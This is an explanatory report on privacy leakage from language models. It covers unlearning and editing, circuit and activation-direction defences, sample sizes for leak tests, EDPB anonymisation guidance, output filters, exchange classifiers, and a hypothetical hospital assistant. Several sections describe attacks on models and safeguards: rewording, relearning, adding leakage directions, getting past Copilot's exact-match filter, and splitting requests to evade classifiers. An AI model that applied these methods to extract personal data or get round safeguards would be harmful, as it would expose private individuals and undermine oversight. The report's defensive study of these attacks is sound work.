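The last defence removed most of the internal traces but barely affected attacks that reworded the question. Training the edit on reworded questions helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wording. More aggressive edits made these attacks less successful, but accuracy on related facts fell by 27.8 points. With another editing method and dataset, attackers with access to the model's weights recovered up to 89% of the facts, and no defence worked against every attack.

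These percentages don't translate directly to personal data. The experiment used public facts with one-token answers, such as the name of a country, so 20 guesses would sometimes include the right one by chance. An email address is much harder to guess by chance. But chance alone can't explain the difference between the defences, which shows that a developer can block one route to a fact while leaving another open.

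### Unlearning in 2025–2026

Unlearning has a broader aim than editing. The model is trained further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, while keeping its other abilities. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. On plain questions, several of the resulting models scored above 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to a model that had never learned about those two. Under adversarial questioning, however, the four models revealed information in 72.8% to 84.3% of their answers, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

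The test covered only 40 questions, and an automatic judge counted partial answers as leaks. When people checked ten of its decisions, they agreed with seven. Some attacks were also multiple-choice, which makes lucky guesses easier. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but the gap between plain and adversarial questions is very large. Asking in other languages recovered information in only 2.95% of cases, so not every change in wording made the models leak.

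Three of the four methods are forms of preference optimisation that train the model away from the unwanted answer, so it is not surprising that they share the weakness of RLHF. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that in an earlier evaluation of leading methods, unlearning was no more robust than safety fine-tuning because both mostly obscured knowledge instead of removing it.

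Fine-tuning a model after unlearning is a stricter test of whether the information is gone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who retrains the model on part of the forgotten material and then asks about the rest. Leading methods have shown recovery rates above 88% after such attacks. If the attacker's training data doesn't contain the answers, the model must still have held most of them. The survey suggests that this happens partly because small changes to the weights can reverse the effects of a common unlearning method.

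Even routine changes to how a model is run might undo unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether knowledge returns when someone samples answers instead of taking the most probable one, or rounds the weights to lower precision. People often round the weights to run a model on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changed the weights by less than the rounding does, the rounded model may be identical to a rounded copy of the original.

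Unlearning can still resist a particular attack, as it resisted further training in *Sleeping Secrets*, and it probably makes models disclose sensitive content less often, both spontaneously and when asked directly. But a good score on plain questions doesn't prove that the information has been deleted.

### Circuits and internal directions

Some newer methods target the parts of a model that produce personal data in general, so the developer doesn't have to delete each record separately. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models with between 117 million and 1.7 billion parameters on European court cases. They then located circuits, which are sets of components and connections that work together on a task, by finding the connections most involved in reproducing names, locations and racial or national groups. Their method, PATCH, disables the important connections that all three types of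 data share.

The researchers sampled 10,000 passages from each model and measured recall, the share of the personal details in the training data that appeared in the output. In GPT-2 Large, PATCH cut recall from about 11% to 1.8% and barely reduced the model's ability to predict new text. An earlier method that disables individual neurons cut recall only to 7.1%. The paper's summary lists a maximum recall reduction of 65%, but its detailed results report reductions of 80% to 86%.

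Combining PATCH with differential privacy reduced recall to as little as 0.01%, but it also considerably raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose from 10.3 to 19.5, and differential privacy caused nearly all of that increase. Differential privacy's formal guarantee also no longer covers the whole process, because the search for circuits uses the private records again. Hughes and colleagues suggest running the search on separate data to avoid this.

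In GPT-2 Large, the combined method reduced recall to about 1%, but about 80% of the personal details that the model still produced were real, up from 40% without any defence. An attacker would find fewer details but could trust them more. The experiment used only untargeted sampling from small models, so it doesn't show whether PATCH would stop an attacker seeking a particular person's details or still work after further fine-tuning.

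In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, while it was generating text. They found directions of change that made the model more likely to output personal data across many prompts. In tests on three models fine-tuned on collections of emails, adding these directions usually increased the number of real records that existing attacks extracted, by up to 13,399 in the largest model.

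Subtracting the directions reduced leakage instead. In the smallest model, GPT-Neo, it cut the number of extracted records by a factor of 1.08 to 5 when the output remained readable. For example, an untargeted attack on the model trained on Enron emails still recovered 2,174 real email addresses, down from 2,428. In some other cases, leakage fell to almost nothing, but so did the quality of the text.

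This safeguard might reduce spontaneous disclosure in a hosted service, where the developer can apply it to every answer without retraining the model. But it leaves the memorised records in the weights. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the subtraction, or add the same directions to make it leak more.

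## Testing and combining safeguards against privacy leakage

None of the methods for removing information is reliable enough to use alone, so developers also have to measure what a model still discloses and add safeguards outside the model. A single leak rate would hide the difference between ordinary use and targeted elicitation, so developers need a separate test for each level of effort a user might put into extracting information.

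| Test | What the tester does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Samples real or realistic tasks that don't ask for private data | Share of responses with an inappropriate disclosure |
| Direct requests | Plainly asks for the details of named people | Share of people whose real details appear |
| Paraphrases | Asks the same questions in several wordings, including some absent from training | Share of people exposed by at least one wording |
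| Repeated tries | Samples many answers to each wording | Share of people exposed within a stated attack budget |
| Retests | Repeats all of these after each later round of training | Change in each result |

Real conversations are the best source of ordinary prompts for a privacy test, because a developer can't foresee everything that users will ask. Aerni and colleagues excluded refusals before calculating how much text models copied in everyday use, which makes sense for a study of what answers contain. A privacy test should count refusals in the total, or it will overstate the leak rate per request. It should also cover reasoning traces and any messages that an agent sends.

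### How many samples a test needs

Suppose a tester checks *n* independent responses and finds no leaks. The true leak rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test with 3,000 clean responses can rule out only disclosure rates above about 0.1%. A service that produces a billion responses a day could still pass the test while making a million disclosures a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million clean responses, and even that rate would mean 1,000 disclosures a day.

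Testers can reduce this number by concentrating on risky requests. If one request in 1,000 asks for someone's contact details, 3,000 leak-free responses to such requests put an upper bound of 0.1% on their leak rate, which amounts to one leak per million requests overall. Other requests still need their own test, because a model can include a private number in its response to an ordinary request, such as one for a letter to a landlord.

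The formula assumes that the responses are independent. If a tester samples 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, and leaks depend mainly on the prompt, the test has closer to 30 independent observations than 3,000, so it would show only that fewer than about 10% of such prompts leak.

Errors in the automatic check also distort the measured leak rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless responses will raise seven or eight false alarms in 3,000 responses, more than the three real leaks expected at a rate of 0.1%, so people have to review the flagged responses. If the detector also misses half of all leaks, finding none in 3,000 responses only sets an upper limit of 0.2% on the true rate.

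Repeated tries require a different calculation. If each try has an independent 1% chance of revealing a person's address, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

An average of 1% can also hide very different risks. One model might reveal each person's address in 1% of tries, while another always reveals the addresses of 1% of people and never reveals the rest. After 100 tries per person, the first model has exposed about 63% of people and the second still only 1%. Testers should record results for each person as well as the average.

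Retests need to cover enough people to detect a change. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, further training raised DeepSeek-V3.1's recall from 31 to 74 of 200 addresses. A test covering 20 people would have found about 3 addresses before and 7 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Decoys, controls and refusals

Testers need decoys and never-seen controls to tell memorisation from guessing. A model can match a decoy's invented address only by chance. A never-seen control tests either real people who are absent from the training data or a comparable model that was not trained on the records.

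Suppose a model gives the correct address for 12% of a company's staff whose details were in the model's training data, and for 9% of similar staff who joined after the model's training ended. Only the 3-point difference is evidence of memorisation. A developer who deleted every memorised address might reduce the rate only from 12% to 9%.

Control samples must also be large enough. In the experiment with Enron addresses, Qwen3-8B reproduced none of the 100 decoys, but by the same 3/*n* rule, its chance rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 6 addresses in 200. The model reproduced 10 real addresses after training, so a larger decoy set would have strengthened this part of the evidence. The decoys must also be about as easy to guess as the real details, or the control will underestimate how often the model guesses correctly.

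Refusal rates don't measure leakage, though they are convenient because software can count refusals without knowing anyone's real address. Suppose one model refuses 90% of requests and answers half of the rest correctly, so it leaks in 5% of cases. Another refuses 20% and answers 1% of the rest correctly, so it leaks in 0.8%. The model that refuses more leaks about six times as often. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.1's recall more than doubled with no change in refusals.

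Refusal counts can also be wrong. In the Enron study, a response counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so one that began this way and then gave the address would still count. Refusal rates are still worth reporting alongside leakage, preferably on harmless requests too, because they show how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness.

### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

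The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information, so it matters a great deal to a developer whether a model's weights count as personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded that regulators can't assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case.

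For a model to qualify, the probability of extracting personal data directly from it must be "insignificant", and so must the probability of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The standard covers both spontaneous disclosure and targeted elicitation, so a model that withholds personal data only when nobody is trying to extract it would not qualify.

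The EDPB's opinion gives no numerical threshold for an insignificant probability of disclosure. A test that finds no leaks in 3,000 responses can't by itself show that the probability is insignificant, and the EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The required level of testing may depend on who has access, since a public model is exposed to an unknown number of people and methods, while an internal one may be open only to employees. Limiting what a model outputs can reduce disclosure through queries, but it may do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights.

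A model that fails this standard can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so its developer needs a legal basis for using the data and must respect people's rights over it. For many large models trained on the web, complying with the GDPR may be more realistic than proving anonymity.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update regulators' 2014 advice. The draft keeps the standard of insignificant likelihood and still covers techniques that people use unintentionally. It also clarifies when an inference from a model counts against the model. The inference must concern one person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data in question rather than on general knowledge.

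This resembles the distinction between memorisation and guessing. One of the EDPB's suggested tests compares versions of the data produced with and without a person's record. If only the version with the record allows the inference, the inference depends on that record. For a language model, this would mean retraining without each person's record in turn, which takes far too much compute for large models. Decoys and never-seen controls approximate the test with less compute.

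A technique can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset. However, in one of the draft's examples, someone infers many salaries but can't tell which is right, and the EDPB does not treat this as identification. The same reasoning might apply to a list of 20 candidate email addresses. But the uncertainty gives little protection if the attacker can check which address works.

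The EDPB's draft also cautions against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, and says that a contractual ban should only supplement technical measures. A developer therefore can't rely much on terms of use that prohibit extraction. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification techniques cheaper, so a model that passes an assessment today might fail a later one.

These guidelines are not final. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The GDPR's definition of personal data could change too. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft from EU governments, dated 20 February 2026, removed the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised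 GDPR definition* (2026). In May, the law firm Legance described the GDPR part of the package as still considerably contested in *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

A second draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), deals with developers who unintentionally collect especially sensitive data, such as health information. The EDPB expects them to combine several measures, none of which it treats as sufficient alone: filtering out the data before and after collection, testing the model's resistance to privacy attacks, and filtering and constantly monitoring its outputs. Developers should also check regularly that these measures work.

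### Filters for copied text

The simplest safeguard outside the model blocks answers that match its training data. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that this filter often failed. When a request led Copilot to change the style of its output, it produced memorised code that no longer matched exactly. Even without such requests, memorised code sometimes passed the filter because Copilot made small errors or changed the spacing.

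To test whether a better filter would solve the problem, Ippolito and colleagues built one that works during generation. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from a list of training text, the filter makes the model choose another token. It stores the list in a compact form that can flag unlisted sequences by mistake but never misses a listed one. The team tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters.

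The filter greatly reduced similarity to the training text, but the models sometimes changed a word or punctuation mark and continued with a near copy. Many of the remaining close matches were lists of numbers. In a separate test without the filter, up to twice as many outputs were approximate copies as exact ones. The researchers warn that their similarity threshold could overcount or undercount approximate copies, so the factor of two is a rough estimate of what an exact-match filter would miss.

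This kind of filter is even less suitable for personal data. The tested list included only runs that appeared at least ten times in the training data, so it would omit an address found on two or three pages. An address may also be shorter than ten tokens. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites the 2022 result as a warning that a safeguard can do well on a surface measure without protecting privacy.

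### Detectors of personal data

Other filters flag anything that resembles personal data, whether or not it was in the training set. The oldest kind uses fixed patterns, which work well for details with a regular format. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested a rule-based filter on private details that DeepSeek-R1 had leaked. The filter blocked all 89 email addresses but only 25 of 50 phone numbers and 13 of 50 social security numbers. It missed all 100 names and every job, company and statement of a person's sex.

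The paper reports an average recall of 0.403, meaning that the filter caught about 40% of leaks when every category has equal weight. One category raised this average because it contained only a single credit card number, which the filter caught. Across all categories, the filter blocked 282 of 847 leaks, or one in three.

Language models are better at finding details that have no fixed format. *REDACT* (2026) compared them with Presidio, an open-source detection tool. On the most sensitive kinds of information, Presidio's recall was 0.07, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.77. Even the language models therefore missed about a quarter of these details. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones, so an attacker could defeat a simple filter by getting a model to disguise its answer.

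Small specialised models can be fast enough to check every response. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels the tokens in a text that are part of personal data and can then remove them. OpenAI reports that, on a standard benchmark, the filter found 98.04% of the personal data and 94.04% of its flags were correct.

Such results depend on the definition of personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) tested detectors that were each set to raise false alarms on at most 0.25% of ordinary chats. Its own detector found 94.9% of driver's licence numbers under the paper's unified labels, but only 59.8% under the benchmark's original labels. A developer who relies on a published recall figure needs to know what the benchmark counted as personal data.

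Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million responses contain a real leak, and the detector catches 98% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.25% of everything else. It will flag 98 leaks and about 2,500 harmless responses, so fewer than one in 25 flagged responses will contain a real leak. It would be better to remove the suspected detail, or send the response for a second check, than to refuse the whole request.

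A filter's average recall also overstates its protection against an attacker, because its mistakes aren't random. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing an address on each try, a filter that independently caught 98% of leaks would cut the chance of getting the address in 100 tries from 63% to about 2%. But a real filter may regularly miss one way of writing an address, and an attacker who finds that form can use it every time.

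A detector that sees only the answer also can't judge contextual privacy, because it doesn't know what the user asked for.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

More recent classifiers judge the answer together with the request. The best results concern instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not personal data. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of rules. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

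Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could evade that system by splitting up a request or disguising the answer. They replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer, as the model writes it, in the context of the request. To save compute, they then added a classifier that needs less of it to screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight target questions.

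| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems appear about twice as robust, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older system, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across all the target questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

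The final version added a simple classifier that uses internal states the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version needed one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

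These results probably overstate how well the same approach would protect personal data. An attacker seeking weapon instructions needs long, accurate answers to several difficult questions, while a single correct phone number is a complete privacy breach. Evading safeguards can also make a model less capable. Two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Repeating a phone number takes much less ability, so this loss of capability would do less to protect personal data.

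An exchange classifier could handle many privacy cases better than a pattern filter, because the request often shows whether an answer is appropriate. But it can't distinguish a patient's doctor from an impostor unless the system gives it reliable information about the user's identity and role.

### Limits on queries, fine-tuning and access

Query limits reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of obtaining an address on each try, a limit of 20 tries keeps the overall chance to about 2%. But someone with 50 accounts could make 1,000 tries, which raises the chance to 63%. A service can reduce this problem by counting queries about the same private person across all accounts. Query limits don't prevent spontaneous disclosure, and they have little effect if the model gives the address on the first try.

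Leakage is harder to prevent when a developer lets customers fine-tune its model. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* points out that an attacker who can only fine-tune on harmless material might still recover private data. Screening the customer's training data for private or dangerous content wouldn't prevent this. The developer should test each fine-tuned model for leakage before the customer can use it, and keep its output filters outside the model's weights. A developer that can't test every version could restrict fine-tuning to known customers whose queries it can monitor.

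Publishing the weights removes most of these controls. People can run the model without the developer's filters, sample as many answers as they like and train it further. The developer can't reliably recall the copies if a new attack appears. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore test the model without outside filters and after further training. Protection must come mainly from keeping sensitive data out of the weights, by filtering the training data or training with differential privacy, because unlearning has often proved reversible.

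The most dependable safeguard for agents is to limit which records they can open. Agents often share information they happen to find, but they can't disclose a file they have never read. If an agent needs a patient's appointment time, the software can supply the time without the rest of the medical record. This works against both accidental disclosure and crafted prompts because ordinary access controls enforce the limit, regardless of what the model outputs. It is less useful when the agent needs sensitive information for its task, or when nobody can predict which details it will need.

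### A design for a hospital assistant

Staff at a hypothetical hospital make 10,000 requests a day to an AI assistant, which summarises records, drafts letters and answers questions about patients. The hospital runs a general-purpose model on a vendor's servers and does not train it on patient records. For each request, the hospital's software fetches the relevant parts of one patient's record if the staff member has permission to see them.

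The design keeps the patients' data out of the weights, so most of the risk comes from what the assistant reads while working. The table lists the main safeguards and the remaining risk for each level of effort.

| Level of effort | Example | Main safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested output | A letter to an employer includes a diagnosis | Limited data for each task, privacy training, a clinician's review | The model and the clinician both miss the mistake |
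| Direct request | A nurse asks about a patient on another ward | Permissions in the record system | Staff with valid access look up records out of curiosity |
| Crafted or repeated prompts | A worker rewords the request until the assistant complies | The same permissions, query limits, alerts about unusual use | Slow misuse that resembles normal work |
| Further training | The vendor updates the model | Leakage tests before the new version goes live | A weakness that the tests don't cover |
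| Access to the weights | Someone copies the model | No patient records in training, secure servers | Personal data the model learned from the web |

RLHF or other privacy training matters most in the first row. The clinician has permission to read the diagnosis, and the assistant may need it for another letter about the same patient, so access controls alone can't determine whether it belongs in a letter to an employer. The hospital can have the clinician choose the recipient before the assistant starts writing, so that the software can withhold the diagnosis from employer letters unless the clinician adds it. The assistant should leave sending letters to staff, who then also have a chance to stop a disclosure caused by misleading text in an outside document.

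A standard filter for personal data would be almost useless here, because nearly every legitimate answer contains personal data. A better filter would check each draft for other patients' names and record numbers. Using the hospital's patient list, it could catch names that general patterns miss. It would still miss other identifying details, such as a rare illness, and would raise false alarms when two patients share a name.

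Before launch, the hospital could have staff review 3,000 realistic drafts. Even if they found no leaks, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10 disclosures a day, so the hospital should keep checking after launch. If staff reviewed 200 randomly chosen drafts a day and found no leaks in 300 days, the 60,000 clean drafts would lower that maximum to one in 20,000, or one disclosure every two days. The hospital could also add invented patients to the record system. If one of their diagnoses appeared in another patient's letter, staff would learn of a fault without any real patient's information being exposed.

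The 60,000 reviews would provide little evidence about deliberate misuse. To test for it, testers should act as staff who want information they aren't entitled to, using several wordings and repeated attempts. They should repeat these tests after every update.

Records sent to the vendor without names could still fall under the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a vendor that works on the hospital's behalf must treat the data as personal if the hospital can identify the patients. A research institute that decides for itself how to use such records would instead assess whether it could identify anyone by means it is reasonably likely to use. A model that the institute trained on those records would need a separate assessment before release.

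The safeguards would also block some legitimate requests. The assistant would wrongly refuse up to 38 requests a day at the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first classifier system, and up to 5 at the newer system's 0.05%. Those rates come from general chats about other subjects, so the hospital would have to measure its own. Each mistake would take up clinicians' time, and, more seriously, patients could be harmed if the assistant withheld an allergy or a drug interaction in an emergency.

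Staff therefore need a quick way to override a block, with a record of who used it and why. This moves some of the risk back to patients, because a dishonest worker could use the override to read a neighbour's file, and reviewers would discover it only after the harm was done. The vendor would suffer little from either leaks or false refusals unless its contract made it responsible, so the hospital should set the acceptable rates of both itself, with patients as well as clinicians involved.
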